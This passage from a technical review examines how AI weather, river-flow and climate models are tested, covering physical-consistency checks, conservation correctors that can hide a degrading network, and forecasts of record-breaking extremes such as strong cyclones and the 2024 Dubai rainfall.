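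Consistency measures provide information that accuracy scores miss. Dunstan and colleagues designed their model FastNet around the hypothesis that many different networks can reach nearly the same squared error. If so, developers can choose a more consistent one with little loss of accuracy. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), which scores how well temperature, humidity and wind fit together in extreme events, found that models with smaller RMSE tend to have better structure, but the two scores rank the models differently. It recommends reporting both scores.

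### Plausible weather from random noise

A prediction can pass these checks without having anything to do with the current atmosphere, because they test only whether it could be true of some atmosphere. For example, the actual weather from ten days in March 1987 would pass nearly all of them if it were presented as a forecast for next week.

AI weather models can produce plausible weather from input that contains no information about the actual weather. Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, started Nvidia's FourCastNetv2 from random numbers scaled to the usual range of each variable. Within 84 hours of forecast time, its maps of sea-level pressure had become smooth and coherent. This happened with all four kinds of random numbers they tried.

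Some variables did not fully recover. Surface pressure, which the model predicts separately from sea-level pressure, still looked mostly like noise. Relative humidity formed coherent patterns, but some of its values were negative, which is impossible. A simple range check would have caught those values, but someone looking only at the sea-level pressure map would have seen nothing wrong.

*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the eight models studied, Aurora and SFNO, turned pure noise into realistic weather. Aurora also produced realistic weather from a picture of a cat.

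The models generated new weather rather than replaying stored weather. Five different noise inputs produced five different sequences. The researchers also compared the simulated weather with the training archive. A copied day should be much closer to one archived day than to any other, but the two nearest archived days were about equally close throughout a year-long run. So the models had learned how weather generally looks and develops, and could apply this to an input that contained no weather.

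A further experiment shows how strongly these learned patterns can override the data. Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the real state of the atmosphere on 1 January but labelled it 1 June. Within days, both models were forecasting temperatures typical of June. The output would have passed a check for realistic summer weather, even though the forecast had started from midwinter conditions.

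Running a model for a long time is another check that doesn't require knowing the outcome. In two-year runs, FourCastNet, an older Nvidia model, reached impossible values within about two weeks, and GraphCast did so after roughly a year. Such failures are easy to see, but they are weak evidence about the quality of ordinary forecasts. When Lehmann and colleagues removed certain internal connections from small versions of Aurora and SFNO, the models' short-range error on held-out data rose by only about 5 to 11%, but they no longer produced a realistic seasonal cycle.

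### Testing how a model responds to a change

A better test is to change the starting state slightly and check whether the forecast responds in a physically correct way. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average weather of a season, which is smoother than any real day in the training data. To hold this average state constant, they subtracted the change the model would have made to it at each step. Then they added a small local disturbance and watched it develop.

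In all four experiments, the effects of a local disturbance spread outward at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected such a disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training ruled that out.

In one test, the researchers lowered the 500-hectopascal pressure surface by 100 metres over the North Pacific and left the wind unchanged. This state is badly out of balance, so the air should first flow toward the low and then turn until it circles the low. Theory predicts that this adjustment takes several hours at that latitude. After one hour, the model had air moving inward at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise, and after six it blew nearly parallel to the pressure contours.

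In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed weak low-pressure areas in the tropical Atlantic, where hurricanes often begin. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals didn't develop, while stronger ones rapidly intensified. When they repeated a strong case with all the humidity removed, the storm quickly died. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, so the model responded correctly, although it contains no equation for condensation.

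The other two experiments also gave realistic results. Steady heating over the tropics produced a known pattern of winds nearby and waves reaching higher latitudes. A disturbance in the winter jet stream grew into storms with fronts.

This is much stronger evidence of learned physics than a realistic map, because the response had to match a specific change. But Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves, and they compared the results with textbook accounts instead of running the same tests in a physics-based model. They describe the agreement as "qualitative, if not quantitative". Their results are therefore compatible with Bonavita's, since the same model can respond in the right direction but too weakly or too smoothly.

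*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which four AI models behaved very differently. Researchers supplied perfect values for one variable partway through a 60-day forecast. Because variables are linked in the real atmosphere, correcting the wind, for example, should also improve the pressure and temperature. Two general-purpose models carried the correction over to other variables sensibly, even in the tropics.

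These tests check a model's response against a known response, rather than its prediction against a known outcome. They work in meteorology because theory and decades of observations had already established how the wind should respond to a new low. Where nobody knows the right response, a tester can see how a model responds but not whether the response is correct.

### When a correct law rejects the better predictor

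Conservation checks also need accurate inputs. Suppose a river basin receives 1,000 mm of rain in a typical year, of which 500 mm evaporates and 500 mm flows out through the river, but the rain gauges record only 900 mm.

When the gauges show 900 mm, a model that conserves water and uses the correct evaporation figure of 500 mm must predict 400 mm of river flow. This is 20% too low, because the river carries 500 mm. An unconstrained network trained on past records learns to predict 500 mm in such years. That prediction is correct but fails the check, because river flow and evaporation then total 1,000 mm, which is 100 mm more than the gauges show.

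The law and the prediction that breaks it are both right. The gauge is wrong, but the check can't show that. A model that obeys the law could also predict the correct flow of 500 mm by wrongly assuming that only 400 mm evaporates, and it would pass the check.

Learned models now predict river flow better than traditional hydrological models. In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that this kind of error might explain the difference, because traditional models have to conserve water even when the data don't. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on about 530 river basins across the United States.

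The study used two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals disagree, so at least one must be wrong. It compared three models on each dataset. The first was an LSTM, an ordinary neural network for sequences. The second was a similar network built to account for every millimetre of rain as river flow, storage or an unobserved loss such as evaporation. The third was SAC-SMA, a traditional model that also conserves water and was fitted separately to each basin. The networks were trained on 1999 to 2008, and all three models were tested on the ten years before that.

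Their main score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the observed flow. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average flow scores 0.

| Median score across basins | Ordinary network | Water-conserving network | Traditional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet rainfall | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS rainfall | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

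With Daymet, the ordinary network beats the traditional model by 0.12, and conserving water accounts for only 0.01 of that. With NLDAS, it accounts for none of the 0.07 gap. Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing conservation seems to reduce skill overall, but explains only a small part of deep learning's advantage. Most of that advantage must come from something else, such as the networks' more flexible description of how a basin stores and releases water.

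The size of that part depends on the score. Frame and colleagues also measured how much information the predictions contain about the observed flows, pooling all the basins. With Daymet data, the ordinary network scored 0.40, the conserving one 0.37 and the traditional model 0.33. On that measure, the constraint accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between the ordinary network and the traditional model.

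The conserving network could also adjust its water losses, which may have softened the effect. If a dataset overstates rainfall, the network can assign the excess to evaporation. The traditional model was less flexible, and with Daymet it predicted far too much flow across the eastern United States. Frame and colleagues inferred that Daymet overstates rainfall there. Both networks still did better with Daymet than with NLDAS, because they had learned to correct Daymet's bias and it was otherwise the more informative dataset.

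A checker who required models to conserve water would have kept the least accurate of the three and rejected the ordinary network. How such models perform on extreme floods is a separate question. A water budget that doesn't balance is better treated as a reason to look for an error, which may be in the data, than as grounds for rejecting the model.

### What happens when developers enforce the law

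Developers can also build a conservation law into a model. NeuralGCM does this partly through its equation solver, though it costs about six times as much to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. More cheaply, developers can penalise violations during training. They can also add a corrector, a fixed calculation that adjusts each prediction until the budget closes exactly. Several groups have reported that correctors make long simulations more stable.

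But once a corrector guarantees that the budget closes, a closed budget is no longer evidence about the network. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, found this out while training CAMulator, a surrogate for an American climate model. Their corrector multiplies the predicted precipitation everywhere by one number:

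r = (evaporation − increase in water vapour) / predicted precipitation

Suppose 100 units of water evaporate worldwide and the vapour in the air increases by 10. Then 90 units must fall as rain or snow. If the network predicts 90, r is 1 and the prediction stays the same. If it predicts 45, r is 2 and the corrected total is still 90. The developers scored only the corrected output during training, so both predictions earned the same score, and training didn't move the network toward predicting the right amount.

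Over 18 passes through the training data, the average correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%, and the network's uncorrected global precipitation went from 4.0% too low to 19.8% too low. Anyone who looked only at the corrected forecasts would have thought the model was improving, because those forecasts closed the water budget perfectly at every step and their total precipitation went from 1.7% too low to 0.5% too low.

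Chapman and colleagues fixed the problem by scoring the network's uncorrected prediction and penalising it for needing correction. The average correction fell below 1% within one further pass and stayed near zero for the next 64. Short follow-up runs suggested that either change alone would have been enough. The researchers have not shown that the corrected forecasts got worse, but a single global multiplier can't repair errors that differ from region to region.

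Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, studied the same issue in ACE2, a learned climate model from the research institute Ai2. ACE2's developers had trained the released model with a corrector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained copies of it further, some with the corrector and some without, and repeated each version with several seeds (different random choices in training).

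In a pilot with three seeds, the corrector reduced the largest change in dry air during three-day forecasts from an average of 1,332 pascals, more than 1% of the atmosphere, to 0.0625 pascals. It also eliminated negative precipitation, which is impossible but covered 33.1% of the globe without correction.

The gains in accuracy were much smaller. Across nine seeds, using the corrector throughout reduced the 24-hour precipitation error by 2.6% compared with never using it, but made no difference at 72 hours. As a control, the researchers applied scrambled corrections, for instance by shifting them to the wrong longitude. The real corrector did slightly better than these in every comparison, so its benefit came at least partly from the physics.

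To find out what the networks had learned, Zhang and colleagues then switched the corrector on and off during forecasts, again with three seeds:

| Change in precipitation error | 24 hours | 72 hours | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector off: models trained with it, compared with models trained without it | +59.7% | +7.1% | −13.5% | −15.7% |
| Models trained with it: corrector on, compared with off | −38.0% | −7.8% | +15.4% | +20.1% |

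At 24 hours, models trained with the corrector depended on it heavily. When run without it, their precipitation error was 59.7% higher than that of models trained without it. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that this gap would grow at longer ranges, but by ten days the models trained with the corrector had the smaller precipitation error. Their ten-day errors in temperature and pressure were still about 10% larger.

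The second row of the table resembles the river basin case. At ten and thirty days, the same networks predicted precipitation less accurately when their forecasts obeyed the conservation laws than when their forecasts broke them. All three seeds showed this reversal, but three are too few to firmly establish the size of these effects. The test months, in 1940, were also in the released model's original training data, so the results may not hold for new periods.

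A further experiment with nine seeds added a small training penalty for errors in the uncorrected precipitation. Without the penalty, models trained with the corrector had a 72-hour precipitation error 4.9% higher than models trained without it, when both ran with the corrector off. With the penalty, their error was 4.4% lower, and the corrected 24-hour forecasts also improved slightly.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers separately score the corrected forecast, the network's raw prediction just before each correction, and a complete forecast made with the corrector switched off. Chapman and colleagues recommend recording the size of the corrections, because growing corrections can reveal that the network is failing even when every published forecast conserves water exactly.

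## Testing outside the range of the training data

A learned model depends on past cases, so researchers have good reason to doubt its predictions when conditions are unlike any of them. For example, a very simple model might forecast temperature by finding the ten most similar days in an archive and averaging the temperatures that followed. If the archive contains nothing hotter than 40 °C, this model can never forecast 41 °C. A physics-based model doesn't have this limit, because its equations still apply at 41 °C. Neural networks are more flexible than the averaging model, but researchers have to test how far that flexibility goes.

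One way is to retrain the model without the extreme cases in its training data, then test it on extremes. The researchers then know exactly what the training data left out, but training is expensive, so they usually study a single model, often an older one. The other way is to take a finished model and wait for events that exceed every value in its training data. This tests the models people use, but such events are rare, and nobody controls how they differ from earlier ones.

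Messori and colleagues describe an early removal test from 2019 on a simple chaotic system. A neural network trained on the whole system reproduced it almost perfectly, but when the researchers left part of the system out of the training data, the network did very poorly on that part.

### The records of 2020

Zhang and colleagues, who found that HRES did better than AI models on record-breaking weather, tested models that had already been trained. They looked up the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 for each calendar month at each of 244,450 grid cells on land outside Antarctica. These limits covered 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data. Any value beyond them in the test year counted as a record. Because the limits are monthly, an unusually mild January afternoon can count as a heat record.

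This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells and on several days, so there were fewer separate events than records. Even counted this way, heat records made up only about 0.09% of all cases, where a case is one cell at one of two times each day.

Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all the AI models forecast wind better. But for record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smaller RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018, and again when they kept only the largest exceedance in each grid cell each month.

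The study covers only those two years because the public archive had no GraphCast forecasts for other years. It also tested only deterministic models, which give a single forecast instead of probabilities.

### Does a growing error mean a ceiling?

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, mainly because the forecasts were too mild. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. A model that could never forecast more than 40 °C would be at least 1 degree too low at 41 °C and at least 3 degrees too low at 43 °C. HRES's error hardly grew for cold records, and its underestimates of heat and wind grew only slightly.

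But a model without a cap can produce the same straight line, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out. Deterministic AI models learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that average is 38 °C, chance moves the actual temperature up or down with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the old record is 40:

| Record broken by at least | Average outcome | Average error of the 38 °C forecast |
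|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 41.1 °C | −3.1 |
| 1 degree | 41.9 °C | −3.9 |
| 2 degrees | 42.7 °C | −4.7 |
| 3 degrees | 43.6 °C | −5.6 |

*Invented numbers, assuming a normal distribution.*

The error grows by nearly a degree for each degree of margin, even though this forecaster would predict 43 °C if conditions warranted it. This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma, so the straight line alone can't show that AI models have a ceiling.

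However, the argument doesn't explain why HRES did better. On average, a single physics-based run with the same information would fall short of record outcomes by just as much, because chance is as likely to lower its forecast as to raise it.

The reference data explain part of HRES's lead. Zhang and colleagues followed a common convention and scored the AI models against ERA5, but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both:

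| Error on heat records, two days ahead (°C) | Against ERA5 | Against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

*RMSE on the same cases throughout, those that count as records in ERA5.*

If each model is scored against its own reference, HRES scores better than GraphCast (0.87 versus 1.42). If all the models are scored against the same reference, HRES is either clearly the best or clearly the worst, depending on which reference is used. The ranking for cold records reverses in the same way. On wind records, HRES had the smallest error against both references. So there is fairly good evidence that these AI models underestimate record winds, but the evidence on temperature is much less settled.

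To try to avoid the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues had also compared HRES and the operational version of GraphCast on only the cases in which both had forecast a record, whether or not one followed. HRES still had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases. But this check used the operational analysis for both models. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated it, both models forecast a heat record in 1,716 cases. On those cases, HRES was more accurate when measured against the analysis (0.90 versus 1.09 for GraphCast), and GraphCast was more accurate when measured against ERA5 (1.07 versus 1.31 for HRES).

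These cases also make a rigid ceiling unlikely. At a lead time of two days, GraphCast forecast 3,888 heat records for 2020, and about three quarters of them occurred according to ERA5. ERA5 contained 7,754 records, so GraphCast forecast too few, but it could forecast temperatures above the previous local maximum.

The operational version of GraphCast underestimated the records of 2020, the test year, even though its developers had adjusted it using analyses from 2016 to 2021. For this model at least, the underestimation can't be due only to a lack of such events in the training data.

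### Training without the strongest storms

Removing extreme cases from the training data can show more directly what a model learns from them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran this kind of test on FourCastNet, the older Nvidia model. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example.

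From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, the researchers removed every moment when the sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. To check whether any failure came from the missing storms rather than from having less data, they made another training set with a random quarter removed but every strong storm kept. Two more sets lacked strong storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the Western Pacific. They trained five copies of the model on each of these four sets and five on the full data, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

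One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from copies trained on the full data, or with a random quarter removed, brought its central pressure below 970 hectopascals, which corresponds to Category 5 in ERA5. The copies trained without strong storms all forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and kept its pressure above 980. When the researchers started these copies from storms stronger than any in their training data, the copies forecast that the storms would weaken toward the strengths in that data.

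The problem did not show up in the usual scores. The copies trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the tracks of the Category 5 storms.

Copies that lacked strong storms from only one ocean did much better in that ocean. For three of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the copies trained without that ocean's strong storms performed about as well as the fully trained ones, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Winter storms outside the tropics often have pressures below 988 hectopascals, but they didn't help the copies trained without any strong tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of winter storms, in which low pressure and strong winds are less closely linked.

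This is good evidence that FourCastNet couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to newer models that learn in a similar way, but they tested only one model and one kind of weather.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a different outcome for StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms. Its developers withheld the most extreme storms from its training data, but it still generated many beyond the cut-off. Its task was easier in one respect, because it only had to produce some plausible stronger storms, while FourCastNet had to predict that a particular storm was about to become that strong.

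### Dubai's rain and the meaning of "unseen"

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. In ERA5, the area around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the 33 mm maximum in the AI models' training data. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm. FuXi's five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm, although its one-day forecast reached 44 mm.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, consider two explanations. The models could have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north.

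To find out which it was, they trained GraphCast further on altered data. They left Dubai's own rainfall unchanged but capped the rainfall from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 storm then fell to slightly above 30 mm, although the change should have made little difference if the model had extrapolated from Dubai's local history. The forecast of the winds and pressure around the storm remained good, and global accuracy over 72 test dates hardly changed.

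The experiment shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on rainfall data from elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the altered data contained powerful storms with falsely low rainfall. A model that had learned the right relationship between moisture and rain would have been trained to unlearn it.

Sun and colleagues also found that a model can fail even when its training data include similar cases. They examined five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each produced more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for these storms peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Part of the reason is probably that training on squared error smooths the forecasts. ECMWF found that its physics-based model had also predicted the Dubai storm quite accurately, so the Dubai forecast isn't evidence of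 an AI advantage.

An event can be "unseen" in several senses. The training data included no rainfall as heavy as the Dubai storm's in Dubai itself, but it did include such rainfall elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The humidity and the southerly wind that fed the storm were each within the local range, but the combination was new. Every copy of FourCastNet was trained on data that included pressures of 970 hectopascals, but for some copies that data included no tropical cyclone with that pressure. Sun and colleagues call an event like the Dubai storm a "regional gray swan" and use "global gray swan" for one more intense than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

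The records that Zhang and colleagues counted are local, so many of them may resemble weather from elsewhere in the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a more formal definition, under which a case is new if it can't be formed by blending training cases. Weather models use so many variables that nearly every ordinary day would probably count as new, so this definition is of little use for finding the risky ones.

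To judge whether a case is really unfamiliar, a tester therefore has to know what the training data contain and which past cases are similar in the ways that matter. Meteorologists could make that judgment about the Dubai storm because they already understood what drives storms of that type.

### Rivers in flood

Results from river models seem more encouraging. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues used data from 498 river basins in the United States. They trained an ordinary neural network only on years in which a basin's largest flood was no bigger than a five-year flood, which has a 20% chance of being exceeded in any year. They then tested it on years with larger floods.

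They also trained the network that conserves water and the traditional model SAC-SMA on the same years. A fourth model, the US National Water Model, simulates the physical processes in more detail. Its developers had already fitted it to data from 2009 to 2013 without leaving out large floods, which gave it a slight advantage.

All the models did worse on rarer floods, but SAC-SMA deteriorated faster than the networks. The ordinary network had the smallest average error in peak flow for most sizes of flood, though the National Water Model was slightly better for floods between the 25-year and 100-year levels. Requiring the network to conserve water made it less accurate on the large floods. The journal has attached a correction to the article and asks readers to consult it first.

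The river network may have held up so well when FourCastNet failed partly because it learned from hundreds of basins at once. A 50-year flood in a dry basin may be no larger, for its area, than an ordinary flood in a wet one, so the network could learn about large floods from other basins even though each basin's own had been removed from the training data. This resembles removing strong cyclones from one ocean more than removing them everywhere. SAC-SMA could not learn from other basins because Frame and colleagues fitted it to each basin separately.

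The river network also receives the rainfall as an input and only has to predict how much of it reaches the river, while a weather model must generate the extreme conditions itself over many steps. If its forecast is too mild at one step, the next step starts from that forecast.

The river network also had a weaker competitor than the AI weather models did. It started well ahead of SAC-SMA on ordinary flows, so it could lose some accuracy on large floods and still be more accurate, whereas HRES is close to the AI models on ordinary weather. Most of the floods were also only moderately extreme. In about 78% of the test years when a basin exceeded the five-year level, it stayed below the 25-year level.

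The ordinary network could still fail on a much larger flood, because its predictions may have an upper limit. It calculates 128 internal values, each between −1 and 1, and combines them into a predicted flow. If it combines them in a weighted sum, as these networks usually do, the prediction can't exceed a constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values, however hard it rains. If that total is 60 mm a day, the model will underpredict any flow above 60 mm a day.

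This ceiling doesn't seem to have determined the test's result. The water-conserving network has no such ceiling, because its output is a share of the water it has stored, but it still did worse on the large floods. The ceiling would matter more for a flood much larger than any in the basins.

### Ensembles and record weather

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because the ensembles learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this and found better results than expected, at least for heat.

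Wessel and colleagues examined record heat over land in 2022:

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score over raw ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | |
| ENS, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast, operational | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

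*Scored against the operational analysis. The first column covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, the others three days.*

The raw physics-based ensemble missed far more records completely than the AI ensembles did. The statistical correction fixed that but made the ensemble forecast records too often. The AI ensembles' probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. They did less well against thermometer readings from weather stations, where about half of the records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for ENS. Some of those misses are unavoidable, since a station can be hotter than the average of its grid cell.

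Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES was hotter than the ENS average in more than 80% of record cases. They attribute this to HRES being a single realistic run, which isn't smoothed toward the average. This can't fully explain the difference, because random variation would put a single run below the average as often as above it. HRES's finer grid, which is similar to that of the analysis used for scoring, may also have contributed.

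Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ENS for 2022 to see how their relative performance changes as records are broken by wider margins. They used the threshold-weighted CRPS, with the old record as the threshold. Measured against ERA5, all four AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than ENS on heat two days ahead. For heat that beat the record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum, they scored 55 to 62% better.

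About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the record level came from cases without a record, in which ENS had given too much probability to one. The improvement therefore mostly reflects skill at avoiding false alarms rather than at predicting unprecedented heat. When records did occur, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was about 3% worse than that of ENS. The sample of heat beyond the wider margin was also small, at 28 cases. The old records were defined using ERA5, which may have put ENS at a disadvantage because the climate of its model differs slightly from ERA5's.

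The results were stronger for cold that broke the record by the wider margin. WeatherNext 2's average error beyond that level was about half that of ENS. For wind, three of the four AI ensembles did better than ENS at the record level, but a small version of GenCast was 29% worse two days ahead. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 no longer had an advantage on the most extreme winds.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three AI ensembles with ENS on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ensembles improved on ENS more near cyclones than globally. But the cyclone strengths they forecast still resembled those in ERA5, which underestimates them.

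Larger ensembles can help with rare events. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the paper on Google DeepMind's hurricane model, reports that ensembles of up to 1,000 forecasts capture them better than the usual 50. But a larger ensemble doesn't remove an error that all its forecasts share. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) used an AI model of weather sequences to generate 1,000 versions of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Even when they started from the actual conditions, the versions underestimated how much the daily maximum temperature rose from one day to the next.

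These studies show that a generation of AI ensembles can outperform a leading physics-based ensemble on local record heat. The models may still be unable to handle an event with no counterpart anywhere in their training data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule this out.

### Safeguards for rare cases

The simplest response is to report rare cases separately, as Messori and colleagues recommend, because a failure on them barely changes the overall score. Heat records made up 0.09% of the cases in 2020. If a model's mean squared error were ten times larger on those cases than on the rest, its overall RMSE would be only about 0.4% higher than if the error were the same on all cases. Only a handful of the 73 studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed looked at record-breaking events. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that researchers should state which dataset they used to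 define the old record, which to select the events and which to measure the error.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services keep running physics-based models alongside AI models. The copies of FourCastNet trained without strong storms predicted that Hurricane Lee would be an ordinary, weaker storm, so a warning system that checked only for values outside the training range would have missed the failure. A physics-based forecast of a much stronger storm would at least have alerted forecasters.

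Such a warning would often be false. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored HRES against the operational analysis for 2020, HRES predicted 68% of heat records two days ahead, but only 44% of the records it predicted actually occurred. Both kinds of model also usually start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere, so neither would reveal an error in that estimate.

A second AI model may be a weaker safeguard than a physics-based one. Zhang and colleagues noted whether each model had forecast a record in each case, then compared the models. The AI models' forecasts were positively correlated, which the study interprets as a tendency to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since any two skilful models will tend to forecast records when records occur. But shared errors would greatly reduce the value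 of checking one AI model against another. If three models each miss 40% of records, all three will miss 6.4% of records if their misses are independent, but 40% if they always miss the same ones. In the second case, the extra models add no protection.

*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) argues that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling" (physics-based modelling), because AI models still depend on physics-based ones for data and starting conditions.

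Hybrid systems combine AI and physics-based models in a single forecast. The two types of model can have complementary strengths. In December 2022, a cold front brought record temperature drops to the US High Plains. According to Messori and colleagues, AI models better predicted the front's timing and position three to four days ahead, while detailed physics-based models better represented how abruptly the temperature fell.

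Some hybrids pull the large-scale weather pattern in a physics-based model toward an AI forecast, while the physics-based model still supplies the fine detail. Canadian researchers used GraphCast this way to improve their country's global model. Other hybrids use an AI forecast to set the conditions at the edges of a detailed regional model. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, using Pangu-Weather this way extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 to 8.5 days ahead. That is a single event, but the review found that hybrids generally improved on physics-based forecasts across many kinds of extreme weather.

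Most hybrids in the review are simpler and use a learned correction to adjust the output of a physics-based model. The correction can be unreliable outside its training range. Wessel and colleagues' correction to ENS improved the forecasts overall but predicted record heat too often. A system with a physics-based component therefore still needs to be tested as a whole on rare cases.

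## Climate projections, whose outcomes come too late

A climate projection estimates how temperature, rainfall and other conditions will change over decades if emissions follow a given path. People have to act on it long before anyone can compare it with the outcome. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard series of tests for models that project regional temperature and rainfall in 2050. The tests cannot measure accuracy in 2050, so they measure other things that may correlate with it.

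Most climate models are physics-based. The two best-studied learned models are Google's NeuralGCM, which combines an equation solver with neural networks, and ACE2, a neural network with a fixed corrector that enforces conservation laws. Both simulate only the atmosphere, so researchers have to supply sea surface temperatures.

### Reproducing the past

The most common substitute for waiting is to run a model over the past century and compare the simulated climate with observations. This assumes that a model which gets the past right does so for reasons that will still hold in a warmer world.

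Two models can agree about the past and disagree about the future. Greenhouse gases have warmed the planet, while aerosols, fine particles that mostly come from burning fuel, have offset part of the warming by an uncertain amount. In a very simple model,

warming = s × (G − A)

Here G is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and A is the cooling from aerosols, both in watts per square metre, and s is the warming per watt. Suppose G has been 3 so far and will rise to 5, while aerosol cooling falls by half:

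| | s | A so far | Warming so far | Future warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive model | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 °C | 2.7 °C |
| More sensitive model | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 °C | 3.4 °C |

*Invented numbers.*

Watson-Parris and colleagues measured this ambiguity by treating one climate model's output as the real world and fitting a simpler model to it. When the simpler model was fitted to temperatures up to 2014, its estimates of warming by 2050 spanned almost 1 °C. Adding temperatures from 2015 to 2025 cut the variance of the estimates by about half, and their standard deviation by about 30%. Real observations would probably help less, because the exercise simplified the uncertainties.

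The years since 2014 are the closest thing climate science has to held-out data, because the standard historical runs of the current generation of physics-based models end in 2014. Nearly a third of all warming to date has happened since then. But one decade gives only one value for global warming, and a worse model can come closer to it than a better one by luck. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore use that value to flag models that are inconsistent with observations, not to rank them.

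The years before 2015 are a weaker test for learned models, because the developers trained them on those years. Many still fail it. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) examined eight learned models that received only ocean temperatures and sea ice as inputs. In ERA5, the reanalysis they had learned from, land warmed by 0.96 °C between 1981 and 2014. Ninety per cent of the learned models' runs fell between −0.28 and 1.18 °C, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 °C for physics-based models. Training rewards accuracy over hours or at most a month, and a slow trend makes little difference over such short periods.

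One of the eight, Nvidia's cBottle, shows how a model can match the past without learning what drives it. High above the equator, the wind switches between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months. cBottle's winds had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones up to 2014, when its training data ends, and −0.1 afterwards. It generates each moment separately from the date and the ocean temperatures, so it can't carry a cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it was retrieving the winds that went with each pattern of ocean temperatures in its training data.

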